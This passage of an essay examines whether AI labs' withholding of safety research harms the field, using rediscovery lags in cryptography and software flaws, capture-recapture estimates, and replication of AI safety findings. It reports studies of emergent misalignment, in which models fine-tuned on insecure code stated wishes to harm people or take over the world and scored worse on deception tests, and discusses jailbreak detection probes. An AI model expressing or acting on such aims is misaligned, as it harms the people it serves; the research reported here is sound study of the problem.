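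The three men also had different knowledge of the company. Gao acknowledged that his experience was probably unusual, because he is more willing than most to ignore the company's incentives, so his account, though good evidence about his own work, is weak evidence about his colleagues'. He also said that he had heard from people he trusts about blocked papers, and that these cases were probably real. Adler left the company in 2024, before French-Owen and Gao wrote, and policies may have changed since then.

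*On closed-door AI safety research* adds several anonymous accounts, which differ on how freely researchers could publish. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that getting approval to publish was increasingly hard, especially for a paper that raised a problem without offering a solution. Another former employee said that the Superalignment team, which OpenAI later disbanded, had mostly been free to publish. At Anthropic, one senior employee described a policy of publishing safety research, though not all of it, even at some commercial cost, and a lead researcher said that staff were "generally very free to publish things" but had to weigh the effort. Each account may be accurate for the speaker's own team, but averaging them would not give a rate for the industry, because the post's author asked whoever was within reach.

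Gao also thought the main obstacle at OpenAI was that people had little incentive to work on existential risk in the first place. A researcher who expects a topic to hurt their career or be hard to publish may choose another one. There is then no withheld result to count, so even a complete record of the company's files would not reveal the missing research.

Evidence from another industry shows that the commercial motive exists. The post describes an April 2025 study in which Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people who work on autonomous vehicles about why their companies rarely share crash data. The interviewees saw safety knowledge as private and as a competitive edge for their companies, and one called data "the new gold". A car company can't sell rides until its cars are safe enough for the road, so it has more reason to hoard safety knowledge than an AI company that can release a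 chatbot first and improve it later. The study makes it more plausible that AI companies hoard safety research too, but it can't show how much they hoard.

### What a story can establish

The same story can also fit opposite theories. In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that secrecy weakens a country's technology in the long run. In his view, outsiders can't point out a secret project's mistakes, so its leaders settle technical disputes by politics, and waste and corruption grow unseen. An advocate of secrecy could cite the Manhattan Project as a counterexample, but Kantrowitz argued that a society that becomes secretive in an emergency keeps the good habits of its open years for a while and decays later. The project's success therefore fits both views, and deciding between them would require knowing how organisations perform after decades of secrecy.

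Gregory Lewis took up this point in an online discussion of the essay. He saw no clear sign that long-lived secret agencies had become much worse over the decades, though he granted that it would be hard to tell. He offered some successes of secrecy, including the discretion of the early nuclear physicists and secret discoveries in cryptography, but said that favourable examples like his were weak evidence. The relevant evidence, he wrote, can't be "fully observed or fairly sampled". A complete archive of every secret project would solve the sampling problem but not the observation problem, because it wouldn't show what would have happened if the secrets had come out.

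Lewis nevertheless thought there was a reasonable case for some secrecy, because so many organisations that face adversaries practise it. This is a better argument than a single story because it draws on many independent decisions. But an organisation can observe the leaks that hurt it more easily than the outside ideas it never received, so secrecy could be a mistake even though it is common.

Anecdotes can still establish that a mechanism exists. H3 shows that published interpretability research can help people design more capable models. If Adler's account is accurate, OpenAI's staff can meet resistance when they try to publish on existential risk. An example can show this even if someone chose it because it was striking. But few people in the dispute claim that these things never happen, so the examples settle little.

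An anecdote can also supply a lower bound. Adler's "few" projects are a lower bound on the number that met resistance. An anecdote puts a lower bound on a loss only if it establishes what would have happened otherwise, and most don't. The graphite case puts no lower bound on the benefit of secrecy, because that benefit may have been zero, and MIRI's failed project puts none on the cost of secrecy.

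A less dramatic anecdote could provide better evidence. Suppose a company releases dated notes showing that it found a flaw in a common safety test on 1 March, and a two-person outside team's records show that it began looking for the same flaw in April and found it six months later. If both people would have read the company's paper and needed a month each to check it, the secrecy wasted at least ten researcher-months of their time. Other teams may have lost time too, and this estimate doesn't show whether attackers would have used the flaw if the company had published it.

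## Independent rediscovery as a proxy

In the invented case of the flawed safety test, outsiders took six months to find what the company already knew. People who think the harm of secrecy is overstated often have delays like this in mind. If other researchers soon find whatever a group withholds, the field gets the result a little late and loses little else. People can also sometimes measure the rediscovery lag, the time until a second group finds the same result, but they have to imagine most of the other harms.

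A short lag between discovery and rediscovery is reassuring only if the second group worked without help from the first, found the same thing and published it. The lag also has to be typical, but the known lags come mostly from results that were easy to find again. Even when the lag is short, the duplicated work is a loss.

### Multiple discovery

Scientists often make the same discovery independently. The sociologist Robert Merton called these cases "multiples". *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) cites a list of about 150 that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled in 1922. Merton takes such cases to suggest that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers turn to the problem. The essay *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes a stronger version from 1961, in which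 Merton proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so those made only once need a special explanation.

One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, an English scientist who died in 1810 and left many discoveries unpublished. In the early 1770s Cavendish showed that the force between two electric charges falls with the square of the distance between them, a law that Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published in 1785. Around 1781 he found the relation between voltage and current that Georg Ohm published in 1827. Others rediscovered both results, but the first took about 12 years and the second about 46.

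Merton also warned that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has specified. A historian usually knows who solved a problem, but not how many others worked on it and failed. Suppose each team has a 40% chance of solving a problem within a year. If three teams work on it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Only a few people work on some AI safety problems, so rediscovery could be slow for those problems even if it is quick in physics.

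Merton is less gloomy about duplicated work than most critics of secrecy. Scientists often overlook a published discovery until somebody makes it again, so a second announcement improves its chances of being noticed. A second discovery also helps to confirm the first, though Merton notes that people have sometimes arrived independently at the same error. But these benefits depend on publication. If two companies find the same flaw and neither discloses it, other researchers don't learn that the flaw exists or that a second company has confirmed it.

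### Two secrets from cryptography

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. James Ellis, who worked at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, realised that the recipient could instead publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one for unlocking them. Ellis set out the idea in an internal report in January 1970 but had no practical way to do it. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973, using the fact that it is easy to multiply two large prime numbers but very hard to recover them from the product.

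GCHQ kept both findings secret. In the United States, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in November 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman then circulated a practical method, now called RSA, that was almost the same as Cocks's.

The second secret was differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking codes. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and works out the key from how the differences change as they pass through the cipher. IBM's researchers knew of the technique by 1974, when they were designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES), and they strengthened DES against it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew of the technique, and IBM agreed to keep it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM described this earlier history in 1994.

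| Finding | Found in secret | Published by outsiders | Lag | Secret revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption, general idea | January 1970 | November 1976 | 6 years 10 months | December 1997 |
| Practical method (RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months | December 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | About 16 years | 1994 |

These lags all come from one field and roughly one period, yet the longest is nearly five times the shortest. The NSA's lag is longer still, but outsiders don't know by how much. IBM independently rediscovered something the NSA already knew, but this didn't help the public because IBM also kept it secret.

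During those sixteen years, designers who did not know about differential cryptanalysis published ciphers that it could break, including versions of FEAL, which a Japanese team introduced in 1987. But Coppersmith explained that disclosure would have given away a powerful technique and an American advantage over other countries. Whether it would have done so depends on what those countries' agencies had already found, and outsiders could no more see a rediscovery inside a foreign agency than they could see the original discovery.

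The outsiders' version of a discovery can also be more useful than the secret one. Diffie and Hellman saw that their idea could provide digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message. Nothing in the GCHQ papers released so far suggests that Ellis and his colleagues had thought of this. If GCHQ had published in 1970, someone might have thought of signatures several years earlier. Comparing the dates when each group discovered public-key cryptography would not account for that possible delay.

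GCHQ and IBM revealed what they had known only after other people had published it, when secrecy had lost most of its purpose. If either made a discovery in the 1970s that nobody else has made since, it may well still be secret. The two cases therefore show that rediscovery can take from three to sixteen years, but they don't show how often it fails to happen.

### Secret software flaws

The best figures on rediscovery come from computer security. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw in a program that its maker doesn't know about. Intelligence agencies keep some of these flaws secret so they can use them to break into computers, and the danger is that somebody else will find the same flaw.

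*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Andy Bogart at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, uses data from 2002 to 2016 on 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). The data came from a private group that they call BUSBY and treat as a stand-in for a national intelligence agency. For each year, they calculated the share of BUSBY's secret flaws that someone else had found and made public by the end of the year. They then removed those flaws, added BUSBY's new ones and repeated the calculation for the next year. The median share was 5.7% for one-year periods and 0.87% for 90-day periods. Over the whole 14 years, the share was 40%.

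Ablon also estimated how long a flaw stays secret, using a method that accounts for flaws that were still secret when the study ended. Suppose a group has ten secrets. Outsiders find four of them after one year each, and the other six are still secret after five years. The average lag among the four is one year. But the ten secrets were exposed to rediscovery for 4 × 1 + 6 × 5 = 34 years in total, with four rediscoveries, or one for every 8.5 years. Averaging only the known lags would make secrets seem to last about an eighth as long as they do. The estimated average life of BUSBY's flaws was 6.9 years. A quarter became public within 1.51 years, and a quarter lasted longer than 9.53.

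In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used public records instead. They collected 2,679 reports of serious flaws in four pieces of software and counted how many flaws at least two separate parties had reported.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
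| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. This is weaker evidence than it seems that secrets don't last, because people have little reason to report a flaw once the maker has repaired it. The records therefore mostly cover the weeks before the repair, and a second discovery that would have taken two years could not appear in them. Herr and colleagues acknowledge that the length of this window affects their rates.

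The two studies differ partly because they looked at different flaws. BUSBY kept flaws that would be useful in an attack, and may have been better than most at finding obscure ones. The public records contained flaws that ordinary bug hunters could find, often in programs whose makers pay for reports. People seem to rediscover easier flaws more often. The security company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that its users had rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two tiers.

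They also counted different events. In the public records, a match could involve any two parties, including the software's own maker. In the RAND study, one party was always BUSBY, and the other had to make the flaw public. If a foreign agency found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept it secret, the study would have recorded no rediscovery. The 5.7% is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often somebody else found the flaw. Ablon says comparing several private collections would have been ideal.

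Some of the gap may come from how the figures were calculated. If flaws have a constant risk of becoming public and last 6.9 years on average, about 13.5% should become public each year, which is more than twice 5.7% and close to the overall figure from the public records. The 5.7% could be lower partly because it is a median. If the shares for five separate years were 2%, 4%, 6%, 20% and 40%, the median would be 6% but the average would be over 14%. Flaws that BUSBY found in November also had only a few weeks to become public before the year's count. Some flaws may also have become public without being rediscovered, which would shorten the estimated average life. The match with the public records may still be a coincidence, since the two sets of flaws are so different.

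Estimates of the rediscovery rate differ even for a single program. An earlier study by Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner put Chrome's rate at 4.6%, while *Taking Stock* put it at 10.8%. The first version of *Taking Stock* gave a figure about three percentage points higher because it included repeat reports from one person or from Google's own automatic testing system. Counts can also be too low. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so the count omits the best-known rediscovery in the field. Including it would have raised OpenSSL's rate from 3.5% to 5.3%.

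In the first version, Herr and colleagues also suggested that rediscovered US government secrets might account for up to a third of the zero-day flaws detected in use each year. They removed this from the revision and wrote that nobody has shown publicly how the government's flaws differ from others. The same gap makes it hard to apply any of these rates to AI safety. A finding that requires months of work inside a company's best model may resemble one of BUSBY's flaws, while a small improvement that nobody wrote up may be more like a bug in Chrome, and other teams may find it constantly.

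### Hints and leaks

Neither study could confirm that the second finder had worked independently. Herr and colleagues point out that researchers follow one another's work. Anyone who followed a few well-known bug hunters in 2017 could have guessed that Microsoft's malware scanner was worth examining, without knowing any of its flaws. AI safety researchers can get similar hints from a company's job advertisements.

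Leaks are harder to rule out. Dark Reading's *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows* reports that, according to Ablon, nobody RAND spoke to believed that anyone had discovered their flaws through a leak or a customer's use of them. They might not have known, though, since people who take a secret rarely announce it. BUSBY had also bought about 4% of its flaws from outsiders, so at least one other party knew about those from the start.

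If outsiders appear to rediscover a result but actually learned of it through a leak, the measured lag understates how long secrecy would have delayed them on their own. The shorter lag is still the right one to use if staff will continue to change jobs and talk to friends, because such leaks are part of what happens when a company withholds a result. But if a company plans to guard its research much more tightly, lags from a period with more leaks will be too short.

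### An argument that works both ways

People in computer security and AI safety draw opposite conclusions from a high rediscovery rate. Ablon treats a large overlap between what two adversaries know as a reason to disclose a flaw, because if the other side probably knows about it too, keeping it secret leaves everyone's computers open to attack. In the dispute about AI safety research, a large overlap supports the claim that withholding results does little harm, because somebody else will supply them.

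Both conclusions can be right, since one applies if the second finder is an attacker and the other if it is a researcher who will publish. But a laboratory that withholds a jailbreak can't easily use both arguments at once. If others will find it within two months, little defensive work is lost, but secrecy also provides little protection because attackers will have it by then too. If nobody will find it for five years, secrecy may protect people for that long but also leave other companies' models unrepaired. To claim that secrecy provides a lot of protection and that little defensive work is lost, the laboratory would need some reason to expect researchers to find the jailbreak much sooner than attackers do and to share it without the attackers noticing.

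The size of the overlap also doesn't show how useful disclosure would be. Ablon gives two explanations for a low rediscovery rate. The flaws may be hard to find, in which case an undisclosed flaw is likely to stay secret. Or there may be so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one, in which case fixing one protects people very little because an attacker can use another. Similarly, if a model has thousands of jailbreaks, publishing one would teach defenders little unless it revealed a general weakness.

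### Sparse autoencoders

AI safety has its own well-known case of near-simultaneous discovery. A single unit inside a language model often responds to several unrelated things, such as French text and legal citations, which makes the model hard to interpret. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network meant to undo this. It is trained to reproduce the model's internal activity from a long list of components, using only a few at a time. Many of these components correspond to one recognisable concept.

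On 15 September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied much the same method to a very small language model. Someone who knew only these dates might conclude that nobody would have lost anything if Anthropic had kept its paper secret.

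That is roughly true of the basic method, but both groups started from the same public work. In September 2022 Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which described the problem and discussed approaches of this kind. That December Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report in which they used sparse autoencoders to recover concepts from artificial data. Sharkey later became one of Cunningham's co-authors, and members of that team posted early results from real language models in summer 2023. Anthropic's later paper cites these reports and describes them as independent investigations in response to *Toy Models*.

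Even if the groups worked separately in 2023, the outside team had read Anthropic's account of the problem, and Anthropic could read the outside team's progress reports. The case suggests that withholding a result may do little harm if the papers leading up to it are public. It is very weak evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had also withheld *Toy Models*. Outsiders might still have reached the same result, because neuroscientists had used sparse coding since the 1990s and another team had applied a related method to Transformers in 2021. They would probably have needed longer, but nobody can say how much longer.

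For years, a company could see other researchers quickly rediscover its unpublished findings. It could then conclude that secrecy is harmless and stop publishing the papers that had made rediscovery quick.

The two papers also differed in that Cunningham's team worked with larger models, while Anthropic examined one tiny model in great detail. The three-week lag applies to the idea they shared. The detailed analysis had no known independent counterpart, so its lag is unknown, and a researcher who matches papers by their main idea will miss the analysis. The overlap was also useful in the way Merton described, because readers could see that the method worked for two teams on different models.

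### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, release them, and then catch a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about 30% of all the fish.

In principle, an auditor could use the same method on two closed research groups. Suppose, to take an invented case, that group A holds 40 results, group B holds 30, and 12 are on both lists. Group B has found 12 of A's 40 results, or 30%. If it has found 30% of everything there is to find, its 30 results imply a total of 100:

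Estimated total = (A's results × B's results) / shared results = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the groups hold 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different results, so an estimated 42 are known to neither. By comparing the two private collections, as Ablon wanted to do, the auditor also learns the rediscovery rate without waiting for anyone to publish. B has found 30% of A's results, and A has found 40% of B's.

The rediscovery rates are simple counts, but the total of 100 assumes that every result is equally easy to find, which is almost certainly false. Suppose there are really 180 results, 30 easy and 150 hard.

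| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results that exist | 30 | 150 | 180 |
| Found by A | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by B | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Found by both (expected) | 20 × 15 / 30 = 10 | 20 × 15 / 150 = 2 | 12 |
| Found by neither | 5 | 117 | 122 |

The auditor sees the same lists as before, with 40 and 30 results, 12 of them shared, and again estimates a total of 100. That would leave 42 results that neither group has found, but the true number is 122, nearly three times as many. The estimate is too low because ten of the twelve shared results are easy ones. The groups have found most of the easy results and few of the others, so their overlap overstates how much of the whole field they have covered.

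This error has a general form. If p and q are the chances that A and B find a given result, the auditor's estimate is on average close to

True total × (average p × average q) / average of (p × q)

When results that are easy for one group are also easy for the other, the average of pq is larger than the average of p times the average of q, so the estimate is too low. In the example, the estimate is 180 × (40/180 × 30/180) / (12/180) = 100. The error would disappear if p and q were unrelated, and the estimate would be too high if each group were good at finding what the other missed. Atefi and colleagues (2023) found some sign of such specialisation in software, since outside bug hunters and internal security teams at Chromium and Firefox tended to find different types of flaw.

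Leaks also lower the estimate. If a researcher who moved from A to B brought along four of the twelve shared results, B found only 26 results by itself and shares eight of those with A. Correcting for this raises the estimate from 100 to 40 × 26 / 8 = 130. The estimate also depends on which results an auditor counts as the same. A strict auditor who matched only eight pairs would estimate 150 results, and a lenient one who matched fifteen would estimate 80. Even if every assumption holds, chance gives the original estimate of 100 a standard error of about 19.

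Capture-recapture is still somewhat useful here because it replaces a guess about the number of unknown results with an estimate, and we can discuss which way that estimate is likely to be wrong. The true total is probably higher if results vary in difficulty and some ideas leak, which both seem likely. But the method only counts results and doesn't measure how important they are. The 122 results that neither group has found could be trivial, or one of them could matter more than everything on both lists.

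### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that do research could shorten rediscovery lags by adding searchers. With their help, an outside team that could try one idea a week might try fifty. Small engineering improvements, which companies often don't write up, seem especially likely to be rediscovered quickly, because finding them mostly takes trying many variations.

More searchers don't help much, however, if they all tend to find the same ideas. Suppose a company has withheld 100 ideas, and a widely used AI model has a 20% chance of finding each of 50 of them in a given run, but no chance of finding the other 50. Ten runs would find about 45 ideas and twenty would find about 49, but no number of runs would find more than 50. Outsiders would see the model quickly rediscover everything it could find, and might take this as evidence that very little stays hidden.

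Google's automatic testing system, ClusterFuzz, caused a small version of this problem. It reported the same Chrome flaws repeatedly, and Herr and colleagues had to remove these repeated reports from a single system. They did count a flaw that both ClusterFuzz and an outsider had found, even if the outsider had used a similar tool, since attackers can use such tools too. Two laboratories that use the same AI model fall between these cases. Each has found the result, so the delay ends if either publishes. But their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between Merton's independent scientists, because the model may have led both laboratories to the same mistake. Sharing a model would also distort a capture-recapture estimate, because it would increase the overlap between the laboratories' lists and so lower the estimate of how many results remain to be found.

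The lag before rediscovery could also grow for some results. If a finding depends on a model that only its developer can use, whether the model did the research or was the subject of it, outsiders may be unable to repeat it until they get a comparable model. Rediscovery might then become faster for ordinary results but slower for those that depend on such models, and an average lag would misrepresent both groups.

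A shorter lag wouldn't necessarily mean a smaller loss. If lags fell from six months to six weeks but outside researchers did more than four times as much work per week, each secret would delay about as much follow-on work as before.

AI systems might also make rediscovery easier to study. A company could give a model the public literature up to the date of a withheld finding, set it the same problem, and record how often it reached the finding over many runs. The company could choose findings from its own files, including those that nobody outside has ever rediscovered, which are missing from every historical list. It would have to ensure that the model had not learned the answer from internal documents or later papers. Setting the problem could also give away part of the discovery, because for some discoveries, including Ellis's, most of the work lay in realising that the problem might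 have a solution.

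## Replication rates as a proxy

Rediscovery lags measure how long outsiders wait for a result. Replication rates could help estimate another part of the cost, the errors that outside readers would have caught. Replication means repeating a study by the same or a similar method to see whether its result holds. If we knew how often published AI safety findings fail to replicate, we could guess that a similar share of withheld findings are wrong and that the groups holding them still rely on them. That guess assumes that withheld findings are wrong about as often as published ones, and that insiders don't catch the errors themselves.

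### Forty withheld findings

Suppose a company holds 40 unpublished safety findings, and 30% of comparable published findings fail to replicate when outsiders test them. If the same share of the company's findings are wrong, 12 are wrong. Secrecy would account for fewer than 12 uncaught errors, because outsiders would have tested only some of the findings and the company's staff may catch some errors themselves.

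The table gives the average number of errors that remain at different levels of internal checking, assuming that outsiders would have caught half of the errors and that insiders and outsiders catch errors independently of each other.

| Share of errors that staff catch | Errors left if the findings stay secret | Errors left if the company publishes | Errors left because of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
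| None | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 25% (half as good as outsiders) | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% (as good as outsiders) | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 75% (better than outsiders) | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Even when staff are as good as outsiders at finding errors, secrecy can leave more errors in place, because outsiders may catch some that staff miss. How many more depends heavily on how much the two groups' findings overlap. If each group would catch six of twelve errors, and their checks are independent, outsiders would catch on average three of the six that staff miss. They would catch none of those six if they found the same errors as staff, and all six if they found only the errors that staff miss.

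One reason to expect insiders to do well is that they have the model, the data and the person who ran the experiment. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) says that leading experts' studies benefit from rigorous internal verification, which the broader research community lacks. But colleagues often share the assumptions that caused a mistake, and they may not want to find a flaw in a result their product depends on.

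The share of withheld findings that are wrong could also differ from 30%. If the company shelves results because they look doubtful, perhaps half are wrong, and the loss in the "as good as outsiders" row rises from 3 errors to 5. If it mostly withholds its best-tested techniques and 10% are wrong, the loss falls to 1. A wrong finding could also do a lot of harm if it is built into the tests used to decide whether to release a model, but does little if nobody uses it.

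### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. (Fine-tuning is extra training of a finished model, usually on a narrow task.) The model then gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, including statements that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and many other groups have since tried to repeat or extend the finding.

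The largest attempt is Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where training on insecure code raised misalignment by 13.4 percentage points on their own benchmark and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. They then took 12 open models from four families and trained one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code. They had each copy complete 240 neutral sentences three times and compared the results. They did all this with two random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training.

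Their results give very different replication rates, depending on what counts as a success:

| What counts as a success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The effect appears in GPT-4o | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| It appears in an open model with both seeds | 2 of 12 | 17% |
| It appears in an open model with at least one seed | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| It appears in a single pairing of open model and seed | 7 of 24 | 29% |

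A researcher who used only one seed would have found the effect in two open models with the first seed or five with the second. The cut-off for statistical significance also affects the count. With the first seed, the insecure copy of Qwen3-235B scored 1.02 points worse than the secure copy on a ten-point scale, which counted as a success, while a gap of 0.99 points for Llama-3.1-70B did not.

The original finding was never that every model behaves this way, so none of this refutes it. The 17% describes how general the effect is and does not imply a failure rate of 83%. The follow-up does suggest that the original figures overstated the effect. Betley and colleagues' best-known rate of 20% came from eight questions they selected after seeing the answers, while their 48 preregistered questions gave 6%. A team that repeated the eight questions exactly might have got 20% again and missed the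 problem.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found a possible remedy, which is to stop training early. Models learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned, and in five of the seven cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of task performance. If Betley and colleagues had kept their finding secret, outsiders would not have corrected its scope or looked for this fix, at least until someone else found the same effect.

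Schreiber and Goldstein saw the effect with both seeds only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) produced it in a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, by training it on risky financial advice, which an earlier study had found to be an especially strong trigger. So the two papers don't contradict each other, but a simple tally would record one success and several failures for small models.

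Rao and colleagues mainly wanted to know how easily a misaligned model recovers. They repeatedly switched its training between harmful and safe advice, and measured its behaviour with 50 answers to each of eight questions. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, which then resisted further harmful training. But the safe answers in their data were much longer than the harmful ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the quick recovery disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. The researchers caught this artefact in their own work before publishing, which is a point in favour of internal checking. They did not rerun the earlier studies that had reported quick recovery, so those may or may not have the same flaw.

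A replication can also appear to succeed when it has not. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models and found that their susceptibility covered almost the full range of its measure. All eight also became less coherent after the fine-tuning, and two lost more than five percentage points of general capability. A model that has become worse at answering can score as less aligned even if its dispositions have not changed, so someone who looked only at the alignment scores might record a successful replication when the training had only damaged the model.

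### Results that hold but disappoint

Another weakness of replication rates is that they don't measure whether a method is useful. In 2023, two groups used sparse autoencoders to find recognisable concepts inside language models. Other teams have since built on the method, but the more important question was whether it helps with anything practical.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested ways to detect harmful user requests, even when the user disguised them with a jailbreak. They trained detectors on the internal activity of a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, using 4,046 examples, and tested them on 3,850 examples of unfamiliar kinds. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's raw activity, scored over 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Detectors built on a single autoencoder component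 did much worse. Those that used about 20 components could fit the training data, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar examples.

The team partly blamed the test. They had used the autoencoders to find and remove misleading patterns in their data, such as question marks that appeared only in harmless requests. Removing these patterns probably helped the linear probe. The team still gave basic research on the method lower priority, citing their own results and similar ones from elsewhere.

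Researchers disagreed about what had failed. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued on X that even perfect autoencoders might not beat ordinary probes on this task. He thought the experiment tested whether detectors generalise better when they rely on a few understandable concepts, and that the result counted against interpretability in general at least as much as against autoencoders. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that several other attempts to use the method had also failed, and that it should not be so hard to find uses for a good method.

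A replication rate would not capture any of this. The early papers would still count as sound, because Smith and colleagues did not repeat an earlier experiment and get a different answer. Yet their result probably changed more people's research plans than most failed replications would, because it came from a team that had invested heavily in the method.

The DeepMind team could also easily have kept this work private. They published it on a forum, in a list of snippets that they did not consider a good fit for a paper. If they had moved on without telling anyone, other groups might have spent more time on the method, though perhaps not much more. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders at several tasks. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both that paper and the DeepMind post, so the paper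 isn't a fully independent check.

Early positive results sometimes weaken when the same researchers revisit them. The forum post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* follows up an earlier post by the same researchers and calls the new results "substantially more negative". A company that acted on an early result like this and never rechecked it could be relying on a finding that its own staff would no longer defend.

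Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave competing explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. In 2025 a third paper showed that each explanation was partly correct, but that the two papers' methods were too different for a direct comparison. Rerunning either experiment might have confirmed its numbers without revealing that the explanation was incomplete. The correction depended on a rival explanation being public. A company that had reached only the 2023 explanation, and had not published it, could have repeated its experiment many times and grown more confident in that explanation.

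### No rate for the field

There seems to be no replication rate for AI safety as a whole, because nobody has published a survey that repeats a representative sample of safety findings and counts the failures. Even for AI research in general, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) says that few papers investigate how far empirical results can be trusted, and that the manual effort involved rules out large-scale studies. Lan and colleagues mention one organisation, Second Look Research, that aims to produce open replications of safety and interpretability papers in one place. It was still recruiting fellows and a co-founder in early 2026, according to *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*.

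*Reproducibility* describes a systematic survey in cancer biology, an eight-year project that set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. The project could repeat only 50 of them, and the effects were on average 85% smaller than in the original papers. None of the papers came with a full protocol, and only 2% had open data. Nobody knows how the other 143 experiments would have turned out. If 15 of the 50 had failed outright, the failure rate for all 193 could have been anything from 8% to 82%.

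AI systems may soon make such surveys cheaper, but so far their failures are hard to interpret. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, a paper from 2026, used an AI agent to recheck 2,190 claims from 20 papers based on cancer data. The agent reproduced 77% of them, came close on 3% and failed on 420, or 19%. Most of the failures had little to do with mistakes in the papers:

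- Problems with the data explained 251 of the 420.
- The agent's own errors explained 48, and vague descriptions of the analysis another 47.
- The agent lacked the original software in 28 cases and used an approximation.

If none of these reflect a mistake in the original paper, only 46 failures, or 2% of all claims, remain as possible errors. A 19% failure rate would then overstate the error rate about ninefold. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) similarly warns that its own agent failed to replicate several results that its authors are confident are sound.

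*Position* (2026), a paper on making machine-learning results easier to verify, cites evidence that reproducibility rises to 85% when the original researchers help. Researchers with solid results may be more willing to help, so their help may not account for all of the increase. Still, the evidence suggests that a company could repeat its own findings more successfully than outsiders could, because the people who know the undocumented details work there, though they can also pass on the original mistakes to colleagues repeating the work.

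Reading a paper also doesn't catch everything that running its code would. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) applied automated checks to 30 interpretability studies by people and AI agents. The checks, which included running the experiments, raised 51 issues that human reviewers had overlooked, an average of 1.7 per study. An issue doesn't necessarily make a result false, but a finding published without its code may still receive less correction than the invented example assumed.

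### Safety claims that outsiders cannot check

The findings that outsiders can most easily replicate may be the least important. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (NeurIPS is one of the main machine-learning conferences), Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible. By safety claims they mean published statements that a highly capable model is safe enough, adequately protected or below some threshold of danger. They say that in most of machine learning, researchers must disclose more as a claim becomes more important, but that for safety claims the reverse is often true, which they call an "evidential inversion".

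For example, a company may report that outside testers found that its model gave no significant help in building a biological weapon. To check this claim, someone would need the test procedure, the threshold for "significant" and the reasons for choosing it. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, companies almost never publish this information. By contrast, a claim about ordinary image recognition usually comes with code and a fixed set of test images.

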